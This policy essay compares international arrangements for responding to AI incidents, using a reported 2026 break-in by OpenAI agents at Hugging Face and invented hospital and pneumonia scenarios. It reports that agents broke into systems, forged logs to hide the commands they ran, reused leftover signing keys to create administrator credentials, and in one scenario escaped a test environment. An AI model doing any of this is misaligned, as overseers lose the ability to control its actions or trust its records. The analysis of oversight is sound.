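The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. A member that suspects a violation can call a meeting to discuss it, or complain to the Security Council under Article VI.

In 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that they knew of no such programme and had neither the mandate nor the technical means to investigate. Russia called a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, which ended in disagreement. It then made the first complaint under Article VI of the Convention and asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry.

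On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the commission, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes to pass. The ten abstentions suggest that Russia had persuaded hardly anyone. The proposal was also poorly designed, because the commission would have consisted of the Council's own members, including both the accuser and one of the accused.

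Talks on strengthening the Convention resumed in a working group that its members set up in December 2022. The group is discussing verification and two less contentious proposals, for a body to review scientific advances and another to help members obtain equipment and training. The group, which works by consensus, nearly agreed on the two bodies in December 2024. Its members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, and their final deadline is the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software might spot suspicious patterns in trade or scientific data, but inspectors would still need access to laboratories.

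#### Outbreaks of unknown origin

Many outbreaks would fit neither the Secretary-General's Mechanism nor Article VI, because nobody would know whether there had been an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism for these cases. A small permanent team in the Secretary-General's office would analyse genetic, medical and other data from the start of an outbreak, and call in outside experts when needed. It would try to establish whether the cause was natural, accidental or deliberate, but wouldn't name a perpetrator.

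The team's main attraction is that a health ministry could ask it for help without accusing anyone, but it would still need the ministry's cooperation, which is the main objection. The WHO already has an expert group on the origins of new pathogens. In June 2025 the group reported that the available evidence on COVID-19 favoured a natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information it had asked for. Another group of experts would have met the same refusal. Starting early might help a little, because a government has less to defend in the first week of an investigation than after five years of argument.

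Full access doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI, which had full domestic police powers, did not name its suspect until August 2008, after he had killed himself. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

To investigate an AI-enabled outbreak, the proposed team would need a legal means of access to AI developers as well as laboratories, since investigators can't tell from a genome whether an AI model helped.

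### Blaming a state for a cyberattack

No international body like the OPCW investigates cyberattacks, so governments make the accusations themselves. Usually one government's intelligence agencies reach a conclusion and show some of the classified evidence to allies. Each ally judges the evidence for itself, and those that agree with the conclusion publish statements on the same day or soon afterwards. The public sees the conclusion and perhaps a few technical details.

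The WannaCry attack began on 12 May 2017. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later, on 19 December, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military almost eight months later, on 15 February 2018, and several other governments agreed. The EU did not impose sanctions over either attack until July 2020.

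Governments have since shown they can name a culprit faster. An attack on the satellite company Viasat knocked out modems across Europe on 24 February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EU, Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. The war probably sped this up by giving Russia an obvious motive and making governments less worried about offending it.

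Joint statements make an accusation harder to dismiss as one government's grudge, but they don't let neutral countries check the evidence, and the accusers are nearly always allies. Accusers can also be wrong. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea, but investigators later traced it to Russian military intelligence.

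Several organisations have proposed an independent body to identify who caused an incident. Microsoft suggested one in 2016, modelled partly on the IAEA, in which experts from governments, companies and universities would examine the technical evidence. In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of companies and researchers with no government members, to keep politics out of its findings.

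Critics reply that the best evidence often comes from spying, and that intelligence agencies won't give it to a committee that might leak it. A body without that evidence might reach weaker conclusions than the governments it was meant to check. Publishing its methods could teach attackers what to hide. Security companies also have customers and home governments to please. Many officials want to decide for themselves when to accuse another state, since they may prefer to warn it privately or say nothing.

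These objections are strong when the suspect is a spy agency, but weaker when it is an AI agent that its developer no longer controls. The best evidence is then in the developer's logs, which investigators need permission to read but can read without exposing an informant.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, negotiated that permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the two groups and the company agreed on seven questions. Most were about which models had taken part, what their instructions were, what they did and why, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI added a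 question about whether the design of the test had encouraged the behaviour.

The three investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though OpenAI let the team use its GPT-5.6 Sol model for free for the analysis, which the investigators estimated cost roughly $400,000. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

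#### The records they saw

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and had to ask for each set of data.

The investigators could not be sure that OpenAI had given them everything that mattered. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they got nearly 1,200 from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test the collection, they picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.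 Because many transcripts had pieces missing, the records covered a bit over 90% of it. Future investigators who depend on a company's choice of records could use the same check.

#### What they could not check

The team could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so it could not test whether the model would behave the same way again. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

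The transcripts were not fully trustworthy. Some agents had learned to make the log show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found such forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts. Those they found were all small, obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. Agents can also make each other's actions harder to trace. In a separate test, an OpenAI model used signing keys that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

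Nobody could have read so much material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. It could also have lied to the investigators, who noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have. They still think an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time they had without the model's help.

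The investigation's agreed scope left out most of the evidence about responsibility. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or how the models' training had produced the behaviour. Its report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether managers should have stopped the tests after the warnings in May and June.

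OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it cut some details of how the internal model had been trained and used. The investigators could say whether a cut affected their conclusions. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* or see it before publication. OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its key findings.

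One reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American air crashes, and a law to require it if companies won't offer it. METR itself wants much more access for a full investigation, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

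### Could access become an international duty?

Voluntary access has improved since August. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that such access has some value. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

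An outside request for records can help an investigation even before the outsiders read them. While assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that their earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, three months before the earliest one the company had disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

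The arrangement still wouldn't suit every incident, because METR can't see customer data, which would probably include an attacker's conversations with Claude. METR could investigate a stray agent in Anthropic's own tests much more easily than a biological attack a customer had planned. Companies also choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and notes that the signatories of the White House Accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and none of this gives Australia or Kenya a right to send investigators.

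The European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model sold in the EU. The Insider reports that the Trump administration has told AI companies to notify the victims of incidents involving their models and to fix the problems. But a notified victim still has only the company's account of what happened.

Aviation offers a good model for an international duty to help investigators. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see the relevant documents. Any government must hand over relevant information if the investigators ask for it. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and the annex leaves blame to separate proceedings. Under similar rules, Australia would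 have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States would have had to help it obtain OpenAI's records.

Unlike an aircraft's wreckage, which lies in the country that leads the investigation, an AI agent's logs are usually held by a company abroad. An AI treaty would therefore have to require the developer's home state to order the company to preserve its records and admit investigators. Open-weight models would remain a gap where nobody had kept logs.

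Companies would object that foreign investigators could steal trade secrets, and the US government would worry about Chinese investigators in particular. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but it can cover equipment and limit what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. With similar protections for AI, a neutral team could read the transcripts at the developer's offices and give the affected state its conclusions without the raw data. A referee, rather than the company, could settle disputes about redactions.

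No government has demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, probably because demanding one amounts to an accusation. Air crash investigations avoid this problem because they begin after every serious accident, whoever is suspected. An AI treaty could likewise require an investigation whenever a developer's AI agent breaks into computers in another country. The United States is unlikely to accept such a treaty soon because it opposes global governance of AI. But American law could require developers to admit independent investigators after a serious incident and let the affected country send an expert with them.

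## The arrangements compared on two worked incidents

This section compares how coalitions of willing states, UN-mandated bodies and standing authorities might each respond to the same two invented incidents. Every duration in the tables comes from a real case. "Est." marks a figure based on approximate dates or on a different kind of emergency.

### Hospital software fails in five countries

One Monday morning, the software that hospitals use to schedule operations and dispense drugs stops working in Ireland, Poland, Kenya, Brazil and China. An American developer has been testing AI agents built on an unreleased model. The agents have escaped the test environment and damaged the software through a flaw common to all the hospitals' systems. The hospitals notice the failure within minutes but don't know the cause, and the developer's staff are not yet aware that anything is wrong.

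Time is measured from when the hospitals detect the failure. Notification occurs when their governments learn whose agents are responsible. The incident would then pass the escalation test that Gomez and colleagues proposed, because harm has been confirmed in five countries.

| Step | Coalition | UN-mandated body | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to notification | About 9 days (est.; Hugging Face, 2026) | About 9 days (est.; Hugging Face, 2026) | About 9 days (est.; Hugging Face, 2026) |
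| Notification to decision | Up to 5 days (est.; Montenegro, 2022) | 2 days to create a mission (est.; Ebola, 2014); 17 days for a binding order (est.; after 11 September 2001) | No measured case |
| Decision to first action | A few days (est.; Costa Rica, 2024) | About 11 days (est.; Ebola, 2014) | No measured case |

The first row is the same for all three forms because none of them can make the developer notice its agents sooner. Nine days is the time from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's warning. The wait could be much shorter or longer. OpenAI says it warned New South Wales within 48 hours, but Australia's national government waited 83 days after the Medicare breach.

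On these figures, a coalition's engineers would arrive a little over two weeks after the failure, and a UN mission's staff about three weeks after it. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve must answer a request within 48 hours, but that legal deadline doesn't show how soon its engineers would reach a hospital.

All of this comes too late to stop the agents. The developer can end its own test as soon as it learns of the problem, and its home state can force it to act within hours, as the United States did with its order on Fable 5. The choice of arrangement therefore matters more for repairing the hospitals than for stopping the attack.

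The United States would naturally lead a coalition, since the developer is American. Its officials could deal with the company while one technical team analysed the logs for everyone and each country repaired its own hospitals. Ireland, Poland, Kenya and Brazil would probably agree to that. China probably wouldn't let American engineers into its hospitals, and Washington would hesitate to give Chinese engineers the logs. Each member would answer to its own parliament for mistakes, so a Kenyan hospital harmed by one might have nobody to claim against.

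Beijing might also suspect a deliberate attack, which is the kind of misunderstanding the planned US-China incident channel should prevent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message could give only the affected software, the times of the intrusion and a statement that the agents came from a private company's test.

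The UN could include all five affected countries. The Secretary-General could appoint a coordinator whom both Washington and Beijing would talk to, but the coordinator would need each government's consent to visit and couldn't give the developer orders. The UN would also be immune from the hospitals' claims.

Standing arrangements would help Ireland and Poland most. Their technical teams already share evidence through the CSIRTs Network, each government stays in charge of the response in its own country, and EU courts can hear claims against EU institutions. Kenya, Brazil and China have no right to help from the EU's engineers. Even in Ireland and Poland, the Commission might be unable to use its powers over the developer, because the AI Act largely exempts models that are still in testing.

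### An unusual pneumonia in two cities

In the second incident, doctors in Lima and Lisbon report the same severe pneumonia in the same week. The patients in the two cities have no known link. Sequencing suggests that someone altered the virus. Portuguese police find notes on a suspect's phone that look like a chatbot's answers to virology questions, but they can't tell from the notes which chatbot it was.

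| Step | Coalition | UN-mandated body | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to notification | 1 day or less (est.; 71% of 41 health events) | 1 day or less (est.; 71% of 41 health events) | 1 day or less (est.; 71% of 41 health events) |
| Notification to decision | 177 days, including 7 after Liberia's request (Ebola, 2014) | 180 days, including 2 after Ban Ki-moon's request (Ebola, 2014) | 138 days (Ebola, 2014); 12 days (Ebola, 2026) |
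| Decision to first action | About 8 weeks to open a treatment centre (est.; Ebola, 2014) | About 11 days to have staff at work (est.; Ebola, 2014) | 1 day or less to deliver supplies (est.; Ebola, 2026) |

The decision times for 2014 are counted from the WHO's first public report on 23 March. The comparison is fair because the same epidemic tested all three forms. The WHO declared an emergency about 40 days before the United States or the UN committed to a large operation, but all three were very late. The much faster declaration in 2026 was probably due as much to the Director-General's willingness to act before his committee met as to the form of the organisation.

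The last row flatters the WHO, because delivering supplies is much easier than building a hospital and training its staff.

Neither table includes the time needed to find out whether AI helped. The closest measured case is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, which took about five weeks from the company's admission to the published findings. The outbreak investigation would probably take longer, because OpenAI already knew its own models were responsible, whereas investigators in Lisbon would first have to work out which company to ask.

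Peru and Portugal would each command the response on their own territory, and the WHO would coordinate. Both countries accepted the duty to notify the WHO when they joined the International Health Regulations, and neither could veto an emergency declaration. Portugal could also draw on the EU's disease experts and stockpiles. The WHO would have no authority over the chatbot's developer, and if the developer was American, its government would not be a WHO member. Patients couldn't sue the WHO for its mistakes, although an independent review would probably follow.

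A coalition could add laboratories, beds and staff under the same national command. The United States could join despite its withdrawal from the WHO, and could press American companies to search their records. But members would choose where to help. If the disease spread to a third country with fewer allies, that country might get little help, and its patients would have no say in the parliaments that paid for the mission.

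A new UN mission would add another leader to a response that already had several. The Secretary-General's Mechanism could investigate if a member state alleged a deliberate attack and if Peru and Portugal let the team in. The Mechanism would not identify who was responsible, and the UN's immunity would again leave injured patients with no court in which to sue it.

### The four criteria

| Form | Speed | Command clarity | Legitimacy | Accountability |
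|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Fairly good after a request, because only the participants have to agree; poor if the request comes late | Good with one lead state and one host; poor with five hosts, because nobody can settle a dispute between them | Good where the host consents; poor in the eyes of a rival that the members exclude | Fair: parliaments can punish their own officials, but foreign victims can't vote for them |
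| UN-mandated body | Poor in the first days, because a new body needs a mandate and then staff | Poor: its head has to work alongside existing leaders and can't command national teams | Good, because every state has a seat, though Washington rejects global control of AI | Poor: member states can criticise it, but immunity blocks victims' claims |
| Standing authority | Good for outbreaks, because staff and money are ready; unproven for cyber incidents | Fair: written procedures assign the roles, but governments can ignore WHO advice and the EU divides the work among several offices | Good among members, which accepted its powers in advance; weaker outside | Good in the EU, where courts can review decisions; poor at the WHO, where reviewers can only recommend |

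### How the ranking changes

For the hospital incident, a coalition would serve most of the affected countries best. It can include the developer's home state, and its technical team can send one repair to all the hospitals. The EU's networks would come second because they reach only Ireland and Poland. A UN mission would come third, although China would be more likely to work with it than with an American-led coalition.

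For the outbreak, the WHO ranks first because its staff, supplies and legal duties already exist. A coalition ranks second because it can add beds, and an epidemic can last long enough for them to matter. A new UN mission again ranks third.

#### If an affected state refuses help

Kenya's refusal would do limited harm in the hospital incident. The developer could still stop the agents, and the software's maker could still publish a fix. Kenyan hospitals might recover more slowly, and investigators would lose some evidence, but the ranking would stay the same.

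A refusal by Peru would be much more serious. The WHO would still be the best source of warnings, because it could tell other countries what it knew, but neither its staff nor a coalition's doctors could enter Lima. Only the Security Council could override the refusal. It did something similar in July 2014, when it unanimously authorised UN aid convoys to cross into Syria without the government's consent. But Syria's civil war had by then lasted more than three years, and Russian vetoes later closed most of the crossings. The UN would therefore rank first for gaining entry only if the permanent members agreed and the epidemic lasted long enough for them to act.

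#### If the suspect is a permanent member

Suppose instead that China accuses the American government of sending the agents to Chinese hospitals. The United States could veto any order from the Security Council, and few people in Beijing would believe an American-led inquiry. A coalition would still work best for the other four countries, but for China it would need a different leader. Singapore and Switzerland are among the countries that could provide a neutral place to negotiate, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House study of how governments responded to earlier crises (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

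The General Assembly could also create a body to collect and preserve evidence after an AI incident, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. In December 2016, with the Council divided over Syria, the Assembly created such a body for serious crimes committed there. But the Assembly couldn't make the United States hand over the developer's logs.

In the outbreak, suspicion of a permanent member would change the investigation much more than the medical response. The WHO can declare an emergency without saying who caused it, so it would still be the first choice for treating patients and warning other countries. It would be a poor choice for naming the culprit, since it still hasn't obtained all the data it wanted from China about COVID-19.

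### Combining the forms

Governments could use a standing technical network in the first hours, a coalition over the following days and weeks, and a UN mandate when the response needs wider authority. Most of what this requires already exists, but the technical network has no emergency role.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose rapid-response teams drawn from the AI institutes of allied countries. The teams would diagnose a threat and help stop it from escalating, and the existing international network of institutes would host them. Wilkinson and colleagues think a formal crisis organisation may be feasible one day, but that it is best to start with countries that have intelligence-sharing agreements.

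In the hospital incident, duty officers in such a network could compare technical traces from the five countries and ask every major developer to check what its agents were doing. A quick search might reduce the nine-day wait to hours, but only if the developers kept usable records and had staff on duty to search them. The coalition would then send engineers where hospitals needed them. A UN mandate would be useful if the agents had copied themselves to servers in many countries, or if China wanted someone other than the United States to coordinate.

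A network of allies would leave China out of the first hours of the response, unless the members gave China and other non-members a contact who shared the basic facts needed to protect hospitals.

In the outbreak, the WHO would already be doing the emergency work for patients. The AI network would ask developers about the suspect and the virus, and send their answers to the health ministries and police. Doctors could continue treating people in the meantime.

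Poorer countries would also need the means to analyse evidence. Few hospitals could afford the roughly $400,000 of AI use that the investigators at OpenAI needed. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities. At the Bridgetown summit, participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models, Xinhua reported. The pools would mainly serve development but could also help after an incident.

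#### Where handovers could fail

A combined design adds points where one group must pass an incident to another. The developer's warning might not reach the technical network promptly, just as OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread in a public inbox. The network would need one address for urgent warnings, with staff who could confirm that a message was genuine and telephone the right government at night.

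Next, engineers have to persuade ministers to form or activate a coalition. The engineers may understand the danger but lack the authority to ask another government for help. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that governments name lead institutions in advance and check their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. In its pilot exercise, coordination ranked among the capabilities worth having whichever crisis occurred. Governments could also share their crisis scenarios with allies fairly easily, because the scenarios describe threats without revealing intelligence.

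The handover from a coalition to a UN body could fail for lack of consent or evidence. Kenya might have allowed Canadian engineers to copy hospital data but not to pass it to the UN. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, and in 2014 the UN mission began 180 days after the first public report. An investigation that started that late might find that the logs no longer existed.

*The Crowd in the Machine* treats the largest cyberattacks as a class of disaster, which calls for a designated coordinating authority and arrangements to preserve and share evidence. The most useful rule for these handovers would be for the first responder to order that logs be preserved for everyone who may need them later. In its original consent, the affected state should also specify whether responders can give its data to a UN body.

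In a biological incident, the weakest handover would be between health officials and AI specialists, because a doctor in Lima has no reason to know anyone at an AI institute. Each health ministry could name one official allowed to send a confidential inquiry to the network as soon as AI involvement looks plausible.

### Treaties drafted in advance

Chatham House's most ambitious proposal is for governments to draft treaties before a crisis and adopt them when one makes agreement possible. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American-led negotiators had a draft ready years before enough governments supported it.

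For a draft treaty to be useful, governments would need to settle its core, which is its scope, their main duties, the important wording and a general approach to compliance. The rest would come in separate modules, so that governments could adopt the parts that fitted the crisis. Existing organisations would do as much of the enforcement as possible. Governments would decide later how to enforce the treaty, who should pay and how far it could limit their sovereignty.

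Those postponed decisions are the best reason to doubt the plan, because they are the ones governments now find hardest to agree on. The same kind of dispute is still delaying the WHO's Pandemic Agreement. The Kigali Amendment is also a poor guide to emergencies, because even with a draft prepared, it took effect more than two years after its adoption. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that using a draft in a crisis would depend on political will.

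Chernobyl supports the argument that preparation saves time once political will appears. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Negotiators could draw on both after the explosion, and they finished two conventions in five months. The guidelines probably helped, though fear of another accident may have mattered more.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to lead to lasting reform when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, people trust the technical experts, and suitable institutions already exist. The hospital incident does not meet the second condition because it harms China but not the United States. The outbreak could lead to the same arguments about blame as COVID-19 did.

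The best duties to draft are therefore modest ones that rivals might accept without trusting each other, such as warning victims, preserving logs and granting foreign engineers temporary access. Two governments could sign a bilateral agreement on these duties now, and they would gain nothing by waiting for a disaster.

### A registry of response plans

In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would keep and which needs no treaty. He argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain too little about how different organisations would act together if prevention failed. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they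 would do and which resources they would use.

The authority would compare the plans for conflicts. In the hospital incident, it might find that the cloud company intended to wait for a court order, while the developer expected the company to disconnect the machines at once. It might also find that health ministries in five countries all expected the same small team at the developer to answer their calls. Those involved could then correct both mistakes before anyone was in danger.

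Mengesha's case rests partly on experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much they needed to contribute. Mengesha infers that organisations will invest more in a joint response if they know how the others plan to act. This is plausible, but AI companies have legal and competitive motives that the players didn't have.

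The obvious weakness is that a company can file an impressive plan and ignore it. It might also fail to recognise the event that should trigger the plan, as OpenAI's on-call staff missed the significance of a security alert before the Hugging Face break-in. A registered plan would have changed little if they had judged that its conditions were not met.

Mengesha acknowledges that plans may exist only on paper. He suggests that companies deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. He also recommends regular exercises, and argues that imperfect coordination now is better than a perfect system much later. Countries could start domestically or in pairs, provided their procedures were compatible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) offers some encouragement because it finds that China, the EU and the United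 States are converging on similar tools, including graded responses and rapid incident reporting.

The exercises are the most valuable part of the proposal. An unannounced call at night would test whether a company could find an agent's logs, which a written plan can't do. A national registry would also need to let foreign governments suggest scenarios. Otherwise, American companies could prepare for attacks on American hospitals without deciding whom to call in Nairobi.

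### A new emergency body or wider mandates

Support for a new international AI body grew during 2026. In July, Chesterman and Hall called for an international agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), arguing that AI's direction was too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. They were responding to Sam Altman's proposal for an American-led forum. They thought this forum was better than nothing, but it gave the UN no role.

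In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Kenya, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The statement didn't define the thresholds, and the institution's proposed functions don't include sending engineers or tracing a stray agent.

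A former OECD official argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can create organisations quickly when they want to. One of the article's examples is the International Energy Agency, which governments founded in November 1974, about 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. Although that was fast for a new organisation, it was too slow for the emergency that prompted it.

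The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies but describes only two under emergency response. It says such a body might act far too slowly once a dangerous system was in use. It also cites the IAEA as a warning, because the agency opened in 1957 and was still gaining important inspection powers 40 years later.

Jon Truby rejects a "global super-agency" and would instead connect existing organisations. In an article republished as Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, he proposes a UN-based plan with common triggers, a global coordinator and secure communications that could fall back on radio. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) criticised the version in *Time* magazine for treating panic as the real danger and neglecting breakdowns that nobody can readily fix. The criticism is fair for the hospital incident,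 because better communication would not repair the software. But Truby's plan also includes switching critical infrastructure to manual control, which could keep the hospitals working in the meantime.

Existing bodies could also take on some of the biological work. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and a UN working group on biological risks could bring in AI researchers and pool experts, data and emergency funds.

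Widening an existing body's mandate would be hardest for cyber incidents, because no global cyber body has emergency staff. The WHO has such staff but has been losing them, and an AI mandate could draw it into disputes with the government whose companies it most needed to question. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, no international body has the job of coordinating a response to AI incidents, and nobody has technical teams in place to diagnose and contain the harm.

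This gap is fairly narrow. Health agencies know how to treat patients and national cyber teams know how to restore a network, but they lack a partner that can reach AI developers at any hour and interpret an AI agent's logs. A small technical desk in the network of AI institutes could do this under written agreements with the WHO and the national cyber teams. The desk would have no authority to command other organizations, which would avoid the kind of rivalry that complicated the UN's Ebola mission.

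For now, the desk with wider mandates is a better choice than a separate AI agency, because a new agency would have no more access to developers' records unless the developers' home states agreed. A separate agency would have a clearer public identity and could give countries outside the alliances a vote on how it worked. Its supporters can also fairly object that a desk run by a few rich countries' institutes would serve those countries first. Giving affected regions seats on the desk and requiring it to answer every government would reduce that bias without the long wait for a new treaty.
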